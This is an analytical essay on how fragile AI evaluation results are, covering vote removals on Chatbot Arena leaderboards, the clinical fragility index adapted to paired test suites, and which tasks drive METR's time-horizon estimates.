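Removing a random 1% of a dataset typically moves a result by about a tenth of its standard error. On Chatbot Arena, such removals displaced the top model in 23 of 100 trials, which suggests that its lead was less than a tenth of a standard error, too small to be evidence that it was better than the runner-up.

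To see how much the closeness of the top two models mattered, Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted every vote involving the second-placed model and ran their check again. Changing the leader then took 38 removals. When they also deleted the votes involving the models in third, fourth and fifth place, it took 63. The number rises as the nearest rival gets weaker, but 63 votes are still only about 0.1% of the original dataset.

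The 0.1% figure makes the leader's position look more precarious than it was. In every case examined, the removed votes all involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. With more than 40 models on the leaderboard, presumably most of the 57,477 votes involved neither. The 63 votes would be considerably more than 0.1% of those that bear directly on the comparison.

On all the other leaderboards, the leader stayed in first place in all 100 random trials. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a lead of about a third of a standard error would usually pass the same test, and a lead that small could easily be luck.

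The rankings based on bootstrap intervals provide a fairer test, because they don't put near-tied models in order. Removing less than 1% of the votes still changed the top group on Search Arena, Vision Arena and both versions of Chatbot Arena. However, a rule that puts models into groups also has a cutoff, and a model will often fall just on one side of it. On Webdev Arena, one model held first place alone, and 160 votes, or 1.5% of the total, had to be removed before it shared that place.

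The objection therefore seems right about the best-known result. Two votes could decide the order of the top two models because the data barely distinguished them, which a ranking of first and second doesn't show. But a near tie can't explain the Oregon result, which was 5.5 standard errors from zero and still changed sign when 0.66% of the sample was removed.

### When the search misses a smaller set

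Removing a set of items, refitting the model and seeing the conclusion reverse proves that the conclusion depends on those items. Refitting confirmed the reversal for all nine sets behind the first-place counts in the table. But if the search finds no small set, one may still exist. Likewise, a set of 92 votes that reverses a ranking shows that the reversal count is at most 92. When Huang, Shen and colleagues describe MT-bench as robust to removing 1% of its votes, they mean that their search found no set that small.

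Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show how the search can go wrong even when the model is a straight line fitted to a handful of points. One problem is that influence functions underestimate the effect of removing points with high leverage. Leverage is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself, and it is high for points far from the rest. The true effect of removing a point with leverage h is its influence-function estimate divided by 1 − h. For a point with leverage 0.5, the estimate is therefore half the true effect, and the point may end up too far down the sorted list.

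Analysts can correct for leverage, but items can also act together. Suppose two identical points lie far from all the others. Removing one of them changes little, because the other still holds the line in place. This is the masking that can defeat leave-one-out analysis, and Hu and colleagues calculate how large it can get. Removing all c copies of a point has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one copy. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4 each, the ratio is 6, whereas adding up the separate effects would give 2. As the combined leverage ch approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit.

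Conversely, two points may each move the result towards reversal when removed alone, but removing both may move it less than removing just one of them. A search that takes the top two points from a sorted list would then choose a worse set than a single point.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports a similar failure in choosing training images for a small image classifier. The images with the best individual influence scores made a worse training set than images picked at random, because the selection left out entire classes.

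These problems are probably mild for first place on Chatbot Arena. The top models have a great many votes, so any one vote has little leverage, and two votes can't mask each other much. The problems are more likely to be serious for a model that is new to a leaderboard and has only a few votes.

Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, checked how far published counts were from the truth. In the simplest version of each microcredit trial, the result is just the difference between two group averages, and they found a quick way to compute the exact answer. For any number of removals from each group, the best choice is to take the highest values from the group that is ahead and the lowest from the group that is behind. A computer only has to try the different ways of dividing the removals between the two groups. (The same method would work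 for two AI models that evaluators had tested on separate sets of items.)

The counts that Broderick and colleagues reported for a change of sign were correct in five of the seven trials and one too high in the other two (14 instead of 13 for Bosnia, and 16 instead of 15 for Mongolia). The shortcut therefore works very well for small sets and simple models.

The shortcut did much worse on an artificial dataset with 1,000 points and four explanatory variables, where it needed 922 removals to reverse a coefficient. Freund and Hopkins did it with 409. They also proved that at least 102 removals were necessary, so the true minimum is between 102 and 409. The shortcut's failure is less surprising given that a straight-line prediction is only reliable close to where it starts, and the trend in this dataset was too strong for any small set of removals to reverse.

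Two published studies used the shortcut to argue that their results were robust, but Freund and Hopkins found smaller sets that overturned both. One study, on voting rights and imprisonment in the American South, reported that overturning its result would require removing at least 97 of its 504 observations, or 19%. Freund and Hopkins found a set of 28. The other, on political freedom and reported economic growth, put the minimum at about 5% of observations, and they found a set of about 3%.

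Masking explains only part of these gaps. Freund and Hopkins ran the shortcut on the imprisonment data with their own software and found a set of 33, so most of the drop from 97 to 28 came from the change of software. They suspect that the earlier calculations were numerically unstable. Both studies also mistook the size of the set they had found for the minimum needed, when it was only an upper limit. Freund and Hopkins could not establish a useful lower limit for either study, so even 28 may be too high.

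A simple improvement is to remove the single most influential item, refit the model, recompute all the influences, and repeat. This greedy search requires one refit per removal, but it reveals items that were masked until their partner was removed. Huang, Burt and colleagues compared it with several other methods on real and artificial data, using straight-line models, and only the greedy search passed all their tests. In Freund and Hopkins's comparison, it gave the exact answer for all seven microcredit trials and found a set of 29 in the imprisonment data, one more than the smallest known set.

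Greedy search can still fail, because it never puts an item back. In Konrad and Kuschnig's five-point example, it would first remove the most influential single point, which isn't among the best three, so it could never find that set. Huang, Shen and colleagues did not use greedy search on the leaderboards, since they only needed to show that small decisive sets exist. Greedy search might lower some of their larger counts.

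Suites made up of scenarios are often small enough to search without a shortcut. AM-Bench has 35 scenarios, which can form 595 pairs, 6,545 triples and 52,360 sets of four. At one second per refit, a computer could try every set of up to four scenarios in about 17 hours. If none of them reversed the conclusion, the evaluators would know for certain that reversing it takes at least five scenarios.

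## The fragility index of clinical trials, applied to test suites

One model's lead over another can lose statistical significance long before their order reverses. Medical researchers use the fragility index to measure how easily a trial's result loses significance. The index is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for that to happen. The analyst keeps every patient in the data but supposes that some had different outcomes.

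Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, introduced the fragility index with two imaginary trials of drugs to prevent heart attacks. In the small trial, 1 of 100 patients on the drug has a heart attack, compared with 9 of 100 on a placebo. In the large trial, the figures are 200 of 4,000 and 250 of 4,000. Both trials have a p-value of about 0.02. If one more patient on the drug had a heart attack in the small trial, the p-value would rise to 0.06 and the result would no longer be statistically significant, so the fragility index is 1. The large trial would lose significance only after about nine more heart attacks among patients on the drug.

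To calculate the index, the analyst takes the group with fewer events, such as heart attacks or deaths, and changes one patient in it from no event to an event. The analyst then recalculates the p-value with Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, and repeats both steps until the p-value reaches 0.05.

### Fragility in medicine

Walsh and colleagues calculated the index for 399 trials that five leading medical journals published between 2004 and 2010, all with a significant result in the abstract. The median trial had 682 patients, 112 events and a fragility index of 8. A quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. Forty had an index of zero because their results weren't significant under Fisher's test. Most of those had used methods that account for the timing of events as well as their number.

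The best-known finding concerns patients whose outcomes are unknown because the trial lost contact with them. Of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost, 162 (53%) had lost more than their fragility index. This is less serious than it sounds, because the median trial had lost nine patients and, going by the medians, about one patient in six had an event. Nine missing patients would typically add one or two events, spread over both groups. They would threaten a typical result only if they fared much worse than everyone else, or if the two groups lost different kinds of patients. That does happen, for example when people leave a trial because the treatment is making them ill.

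Walsh and colleagues also describe LIMIT-2, a trial of intravenous magnesium for 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks. Magnesium appeared to cut deaths by 24%, with a p-value of 0.04 and a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. One case can't show that the index predicts which results will fail to replicate, and a p-value of 0.04 was already a reason for caution.

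Researchers have since repeated the exercise in many branches of medicine. Baer, Gaudino and colleagues (2021), in *The Fragility Index Can Be Used For Sample Size Calculations*, list median indices of 2 for critical care, 3 for nephrology and 16 for the trials behind a set of diabetes guidelines. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* reviews 84 of these surveys from that specialty alone.

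The idea is older than the 2014 paper. In 1990, the epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein proposed a "unit fragility index". He changed one patient from no event to an event in one group and did the opposite in the other, which kept the total number of events the same. He then measured how far the estimated effect moved. Walsh and colleagues preferred to count patients because they thought a count would be easier to interpret.

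The fragility index ignores the size of the trial, so some researchers divide it by the number of patients to get the fragility quotient. The small imaginary trial has a quotient of 1/200, or 0.5%, and the large one has a quotient of about 9/8,000, or 0.1%. The small trial is therefore more fragile by the index, but the large one is more fragile by the quotient. The index is the better guide if any trial, whatever its size, is likely to contain one or two wrongly recorded outcomes, and the quotient is better if a fixed percentage of all records is wrong.

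The reverse fragility index is the smallest number of changed outcomes that would make a nonsignificant result significant. Khan, Fonarow and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index to Statistically Nonsignificant Randomized Clinical Trial*, calculated it for 167 trials whose main result was not significant. The median was 8, or 0.8% of the patients. In 41% of the trials, more patients were lost to follow-up than the index. One example is STICH, a heart surgery trial with a reverse index of 5, whose result was not significant after five years but was after ten.

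### Two models, one set of items

AI researchers do not appear to have adopted the clinical index yet. The closest measure is the "fragility rate" in Oh's study of leaderboards, which is the share of model pairs in which the model with the higher average score fails at least one of several basic checks, such as winning consistently across tasks. This rate describes a whole leaderboard and is calculated without changing any outcomes. The rest of this section therefore adapts the clinical index to test suites, which is not an established method.

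The adaptation needs a different statistical test. Fisher's test compares two separate groups of patients, but evaluators usually give both models the same items. McNemar's test is designed for such pairs, and *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, describes its use for comparing two classifiers on one dataset. It uses only the discordant items, those that one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each discordant item is like the toss of a fair coin, equally likely to favour either of them. With n discordant items, of which the weaker model wins c, the exact p-value is

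p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,c)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

In the earlier 200-item example, A passes 18 items that B fails, and B passes 6 that A fails. The chance that 24 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6 is 0.023, so A's lead is significant. The table gives the p-value after various changes, along with a variant called the mid-p value.

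| Change to the data | Only A passes | Only B passes | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Delete one item that only A passed | 17 | 6 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Delete two | 16 | 6 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| Delete three | 15 | 6 | 0.078 | 0.052 |
| A fails one item that both passed | 18 | 7 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| A fails two items that both passed | 18 | 8 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
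| Reverse both marks on one item that only A passed | 17 | 7 | 0.064 | 0.043 |

Deleting two items makes A's lead statistically insignificant, although reversing the models' order takes 13 deletions. Changing A's pass to a fail on those two items would have the same effect on the test, because both models would then have failed them and McNemar's test doesn't use items on which the models agree. Changing a single outcome isn't enough to remove significance, so the fragility index is 2 and the fragility quotient is 1%.

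The index can be smaller than the number of deletions needed, because changing outcomes can also increase the number of items that only B passes. It can't be larger, because changing A's pass to a fail on an item that only A passes always has the same effect as deleting the item.

The last row of the table shows how a mistake in the answer key could affect the result. If the key is wrong on a yes-or-no item, correcting it reverses both models' marks, so an item that only A passed becomes one that only B passed. One such correction raises the p-value to 0.064. The fragility index is 2, but a single faulty item can account for both changed outcomes.

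Fisher's test, by contrast, gives a p-value of about 0.22 for 150 and 138 passes out of 200, so A's lead is not significant and has no fragility index in the original sense. The test treats the two models as if they had taken separate sets of 200 items, and allows for the possibility that A's set was easier. Both models took the same items here, so McNemar's test is the appropriate one. Readers can't run it if an evaluator publishes only the two totals, because they can't tell how many items are discordant.

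The result also depends on which version of McNemar's test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact version is too cautious and that the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, performs well. With mid-p values, A's lead remains significant after two deletions but not after a third.

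The fragility index can separate comparisons that have the same reversal count. The discordant items for the Phi and DeepSeek models split 1,086 to 1,072, which gives a p-value of about 0.78. This difference is not significant, and an analyst would have to delete about 77 of the items that only the trailing model passed to make it significant. A split of 15 to 1 has the same reversal count, but its p-value is 0.0005, and it takes eight deletions to lose significance.

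All these calculations assume that the items are independent. If evaluators run a scenario 25 times and enter every run into McNemar's test as a separate item, the p-value will be too small and the fragility index too large.

### "No significant increase in misbehaviour"

Developers often want to show that a new model is no worse than the last one. Suppose evaluators send the same 400 harmful requests to an old and a new version of a model. The old version complies with 13 and the new version with 20. Eight requests succeed with both, so 12 succeed only with the new version and 5 only with the old one. The exact p-value is 0.14, and the evaluators report no significant increase in misbehaviour.

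If the new version had also complied with two of the five requests that succeeded only with the old one, the split would be 12 to 3, and the p-value would be 0.035. The evaluators would then have to report a significant increase. No single change is enough, so the reverse index is 2. If the extra harmful answers came from the 375 requests that both versions refused, it would take three of them, which would make the split 15 to 5 and the p-value 0.041. Either way, they are less than 1% of the new version's 380 refusals, so a judge that misses a small share of harmful answers could be responsible for the reassuring conclusion. (It would have to miss more of them in the new version than in the old one, since mistakes about both tend to cancel out.)

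The count depends on whether the evaluators test for a difference in either direction, as is usual, or only for an increase. The concern here is only whether misbehaviour has increased, and testing for that alone halves the p-value to 0.072. One more harmful answer from the new version would then bring it below 0.05.

A high reverse index would not make the claim safe. Suppose another team tries only 40 requests and neither version complies with any of them. The exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant items, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.063. The reverse index is therefore 6, three times as high as in the 400-request example, and the quotient is 15% instead of 0.5%, so the smaller evaluation looks more robust by both measures. But a model that complies with 7% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 40, so this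 evaluation can't rule out a fairly high rate of misbehaviour. Khan and colleagues also warn that a high reverse index in a medical trial doesn't necessarily mean a robust result.

The minimum of six discordant items is a serious limitation when misbehaviour is rare. If a new model misbehaves on five items where the old one behaved well, and the reverse never happens, the evaluators can still truthfully report no significant increase. In a suite of only five items, no increase could ever be significant. *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R*, which describes software for calculating fragility, treats the index as unavailable when no permitted change can alter the significance.

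A confidence interval is more informative for this kind of claim. In the 400-request example, compliance rose by 1.75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 3.8 points. The old version complied with 3.25% of the requests, so the data are compatible with a rate that has more than doubled. The interval is enough to show that "no significant increase" doesn't mean "no increase", so the reverse index is useful mainly for readers who would otherwise see only whether the increase was significant.

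### Objections to the index

Many statisticians dislike the fragility index. Gelman (2017), in *Fragility index is too fragile*, called it a clever idea "built on a foundation of sand". Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022), in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, calculated it for their own field and advised against using it.

The main criticism of the index is that it largely restates the p-value. Carter and colleagues argued this in 2017 using 60,000 simulated trials with 100 to 1,000 patients per group. According to *Reply* (2018), a letter from other researchers, Carter's group showed that a higher index, like a lower p-value, doesn't indicate a stronger effect. The index and the p-value are also closely related in real trials. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, the median index was 3 for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05,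 11 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 26 for those below 0.001. *Antithrombotic Therapy Recommendations in the European Society of Cardiology Guidelines* found a correlation of −0.77 between the index and the p-value.

Baer and colleagues accept that the index and the p-value measure the same kind of evidence, but reply that doctors find it easier to think about patients than probabilities. They also propose planning trials around the index. FAME, a trial of ways to guide the treatment of narrowed heart arteries, needed about 850 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect. Also requiring an index above 5 to declare success would have lowered the chance of a false positive from 5% to 1.3%, and the chance of detecting the effect from 80% to 60%.

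But a stricter p-value threshold does this slightly better. In the same paper's simulations with 1,235 patients, Baer and colleagues compared a test based on the p-value with one based on the index, setting both to give a false positive about once in a thousand trials. The p-value test detected the effect 54% of the time, and the index test 48%. The index therefore seems to have no advantage as a rule for deciding which results to believe, and Baer and colleagues advise against using it as a yes-or-no rule.

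The index also depends on sample size. An index of 5 means something very different in a trial of 100 patients than in a trial of a million, and the quotient only partly corrects for this, as the two heart-attack trials showed. There is no accepted value below which a result counts as fragile, and low values are normal even in well-planned studies. *The weakness of fragility index exposed* simulated studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common target for trials, and found a median index of only 4. An index of 2 or 3 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with a test suite.

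Another objection is that the index gives too much weight to the 0.05 threshold. In the 200-item example, two deletions move the p-value from 0.023 to 0.052. This weakens the evidence only modestly, but the index counts it as the loss of the result. With a threshold of 0.01, A's lead would not have been significant even before the deletions. Khan and colleagues reply that the index helps people see the grey area in a verdict that is normally black or white. This is a fair point about readers who are used to such verdicts, but the index could also mislead. Someone who learns that significance "rests on two items" may conclude that the evidence is gone, even though a split of 16 to 6 still favours A quite strongly.

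The most important objection for AI evaluations is that the fragility index may rely on implausible changes. The analyst looks for the fewest changes that would overturn the result, even if those changes were unlikely. Baer, Gaudino and colleagues (2021), in *Fragility indices for only sufficiently likely modifications*, propose counting only changes whose probability is above a chosen minimum.

In medicine, that probability has to come from a statistical model, because nobody can put the same patient through the same trial twice, but evaluators can run a test item again. If A passes an item in 99 of 100 further runs, a fail on that item is very unlikely. If A passes it in 60, the original pass was partly luck. An analyst could restrict the index to items whose outcome changes in, say, at least a fifth of the runs. But the evaluators would then have a much better score for every item than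 a single pass or fail, and averaging the runs would use that data better than restricting the index.

The patients whose outcomes the analyst changes may also be unusual. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Fragility measures for typical cases* with the 2000 US presidential election. Al Gore would have won if 538 Floridians who hadn't voted for either main candidate had voted for him. Such people are rare in the country as a whole, so a random group of American voters would need about 30,000 members before it was more likely than not to include 538 of them. Alexander and colleagues suggest reporting the size at which more than half of all possible groups could reverse the result.

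In the 200-item example, fewer than 1% of pairs of items would remove the significance if the analyst deleted them, because both items have to be among the 18 that only A passed. But about 94% of pairs could remove it if the analyst instead changed one outcome on each item, since A could fail an item that both models passed, or B could pass one that both failed. The items therefore needn't be unusual, but every change has to go against A, whereas real mistakes would sometimes favour it. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that all existing fragility measures, including their own, are based on the most damaging changes in this way.

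The split of discordant items determines the p-value, the reversal count and the fragility index, so the index adds no information to the split. It is useful because it is a number of items, which a reader can compare with the number of items in doubt. Walsh and colleagues made this comparison with patients lost to follow-up. In an AI evaluation, an item is in doubt if a model didn't answer it, its answer key is disputed, or two judges disagree on it. If two judges disagree on ten of the 200 items and the fragility index is 2, someone should read those ten answers before anyone calls A's lead significant.

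## Why a few long tasks dominate time-horizon estimates

When a reported number comes from a fitted curve, some test items can affect it much more than others. The best-known example in AI safety is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is estimated to complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

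A horizon of 12 hours means that a model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours. The model usually needs much less time than the person, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for 12 hours.

### From attempts to hours

METR's January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are very short tasks from SWAA, 157 are from HCAST, and five are machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

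METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

A model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

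p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The time horizon is h, because p is one half when t = h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make that model's results most probable.

The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task in a family of one. It calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time.

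Repeated attempts at a task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. When a new model solves a task that the previous one failed, it usually succeeds on most of its attempts.

### Which tasks pull on the curve

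The influence-function method shows which tasks matter most. Let x be the logarithm of a task's length and a the logarithm of the horizon. The task's influence score, which is the rate at which a rises as the task gets extra weight, is

(w/β) × (S − p) × [1/W + (a − x̄)(x − x̄)/V],

where w is the task's usual weight and S is the share of attempts that the model passed. The remaining symbols describe the whole suite. Each task has an information value of wp(1 − p), which is highest when the model has an even chance and close to zero when the result is nearly certain. W is the sum of these values, x̄ is the average of x weighted by them, and V is the sum of each value times the squared distance from x̄.

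The term S − p measures surprise, and surprising results pull hardest, as they did with the Chatbot Arena votes.

If the horizon lies at the centre of the informative tasks (a = x̄), the part in square brackets is the same for every task. Otherwise, it depends on the task's length. For the strongest models, the horizon lies above the centre because the suite has many tasks shorter than their horizon and few longer ones. The bracketed part is then largest for the longest tasks and can be negative for very short ones, in which case failing a short task *raises* the estimated horizon.

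A made-up suite shows how large these effects can be. It has 40 tasks that take a person 1 minute, 40 that take 8 minutes, 40 that take 64 minutes and 20 that take 512 minutes (about eight and a half hours). All tasks have equal weight, and the model attempts each once. It passes 39, 38, 33 and 10, respectively, which gives a horizon of 9.9 hours. The table shows the horizon after changing a single fail to a pass and refitting the curve.

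| Length of the task changed from fail to pass | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.1 hours | −19% |
| 8 minutes | 9.3 hours | −6% |
| 64 minutes | 10.9 hours | +10% |
| 512 minutes | 13.0 hours | +31% |

Each change raises the model's plain accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but the resulting horizon ranges from 8.1 to 13.0 hours. Passing the one-minute task lowers the horizon because it makes the fitted curve steeper. A steep curve makes failing such an easy task almost impossible, so a fail there flattens the fit, and the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

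METR's weights and repeated attempts would change the sizes, but the pattern should be the same for any model near the top of the suite.

### Claude Opus 4.6 without a few of its tasks

In early March 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the estimates for strong models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and adds that only 19 of the software engineering tasks were longer than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably.

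Later that month, METR published a note on how much its estimates depend on choices in the analysis. In one check, METR removed the 34 publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, because a model could have seen them in training. The horizons of most models changed by only 5 to 10%, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of its attempts, compared with 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this. The note concludes that the drop probably just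 illustrates how much a small number of tasks can matter.

We find this more telling than a search for the most damaging tasks would have been, because nobody picked the public tasks for their influence. Opus 4.6 would probably still rank ahead of Opus 4.5 without them, since Cotra puts Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6 would be at 7 hours 11 minutes. But the size of the advance does depend on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and going from 5 hours to 12 in that time is more than a doubling, while going from 5 to 7 is about half a doubling.

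A second check confirms the effect of short tasks. METR changed every fail on a task under 15 minutes to a pass, which can only raise a model's success rate. Yet the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, while the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time almost doubled, to over two hours, as expected from a steeper curve. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially. Opus 4.6 had the horizon closest to the suite's longest tasks, and there were no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the right-hand end of the curve.

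This is partly a fault of the logistic curve, which predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a failure on one shifts the fit a lot. METR tried several other curves and found that reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on unseen task families. Sharing the steepness limits how much a model's curve can be flattened by a few failures on short tasks.

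The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates in its note that 80% of the expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated. Capping all lengths at 8 hours lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. A simulation meant to correct for errors in the lengths lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about a third, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

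### What happened when METR changed the suite

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, had already pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity challenges or machine learning problems, which AI companies already had commercial reasons to train for.

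In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The other 26 have estimated lengths.

METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Some of the changes were large:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
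| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the new estimates are within the old confidence intervals. An exception is the November version of GPT-4, whose old interval ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

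Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models soon became too capable for the new suite to measure reliably as well. In May 2026, when METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

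METR published another update on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

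Adding longer tasks should help with this problem. If a suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of a model's horizon, the centre of the informative tasks moves closer to the horizon, and passes on long tasks and failures on short ones lose some of their extra influence on the estimate. Adding only a handful of very long tasks would help much less, and the estimate could come to depend on those few instead. The lengths of very long tasks are also harder to measure, since few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

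Nguyen and Fithian also caution that METR's curve assumes each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. That is roughly true of the tasks up to about a day long, but there is no reason in principle why it should hold for longer ones.

### The trend and the individual estimates

METR has always emphasized the growth of time horizons more than any one model's figure. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, writes in a January 2026 note for METR that the growth rate would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

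Cutting the latest model's time horizon by 40% changes the doubling time by only about 10%, because the trend covers so many doublings. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, there are about 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If we use the private-task estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 and keep GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, there are about 6.9 doublings, or one every 5.0 months. A line fitted to all the models in between would normally change less.

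Errors that affect all models alike matter even less to the growth rate. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis from 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several errors in the human times, including the effect of ignoring failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

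That analysis kept the same tasks and changed their lengths. Changing which tasks are included has had a bigger effect on the trend. METR's January revision cut the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The new tasks made older models look weaker and newer models look stronger, which made the trend steeper. From the November version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, the time horizon doubled four times on the old suite and almost six times on the new one.

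The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because METR did not rerun the pre-2023 models and used their old estimates in both calculations. A better check comes from the original paper, where, without the very short tasks, growth between 2023 and 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period from 2019.

Some errors could also distort the trend unnoticed. If METR has systematically overestimated or underestimated how long the longest tasks take, its estimates are wrong for the newest models but not for the older ones. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that this could skew estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a similar concern that METR may have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. No one can test this with the published data.

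Nguyen and Fithian kept all 228 tasks and refitted the results of 26 models with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

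The re-analyses support exponential growth in time horizons on tasks of this kind, with a doubling time of several months. But the recent doubling time is imprecise, since changing the task suite moved it by a fifth. There is also little reason to read much into whether one model's horizon is 7 hours or 12. Kwa similarly says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

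### What the confidence interval already covers

In response to worries about a few influential tasks, METR says its intervals already allow for them. Kwa says of the wide interval for Opus 4.5 that "we mean those error bars". The March note calls the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It leaves this out of its list of further problems because the bootstrap already includes it.

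The reply is mostly right. Both of the lower estimates for Opus 4.6, 7 hours 11 minutes and 9 hours, are well inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval comes from redrawing about 80 task families at random, with replacement. Any particular family is missing from about 37% of the redrawn suites, so the interval already reflects many estimates made without it. METR isn't to blame if readers see the 12-hour estimate and ignore the interval.

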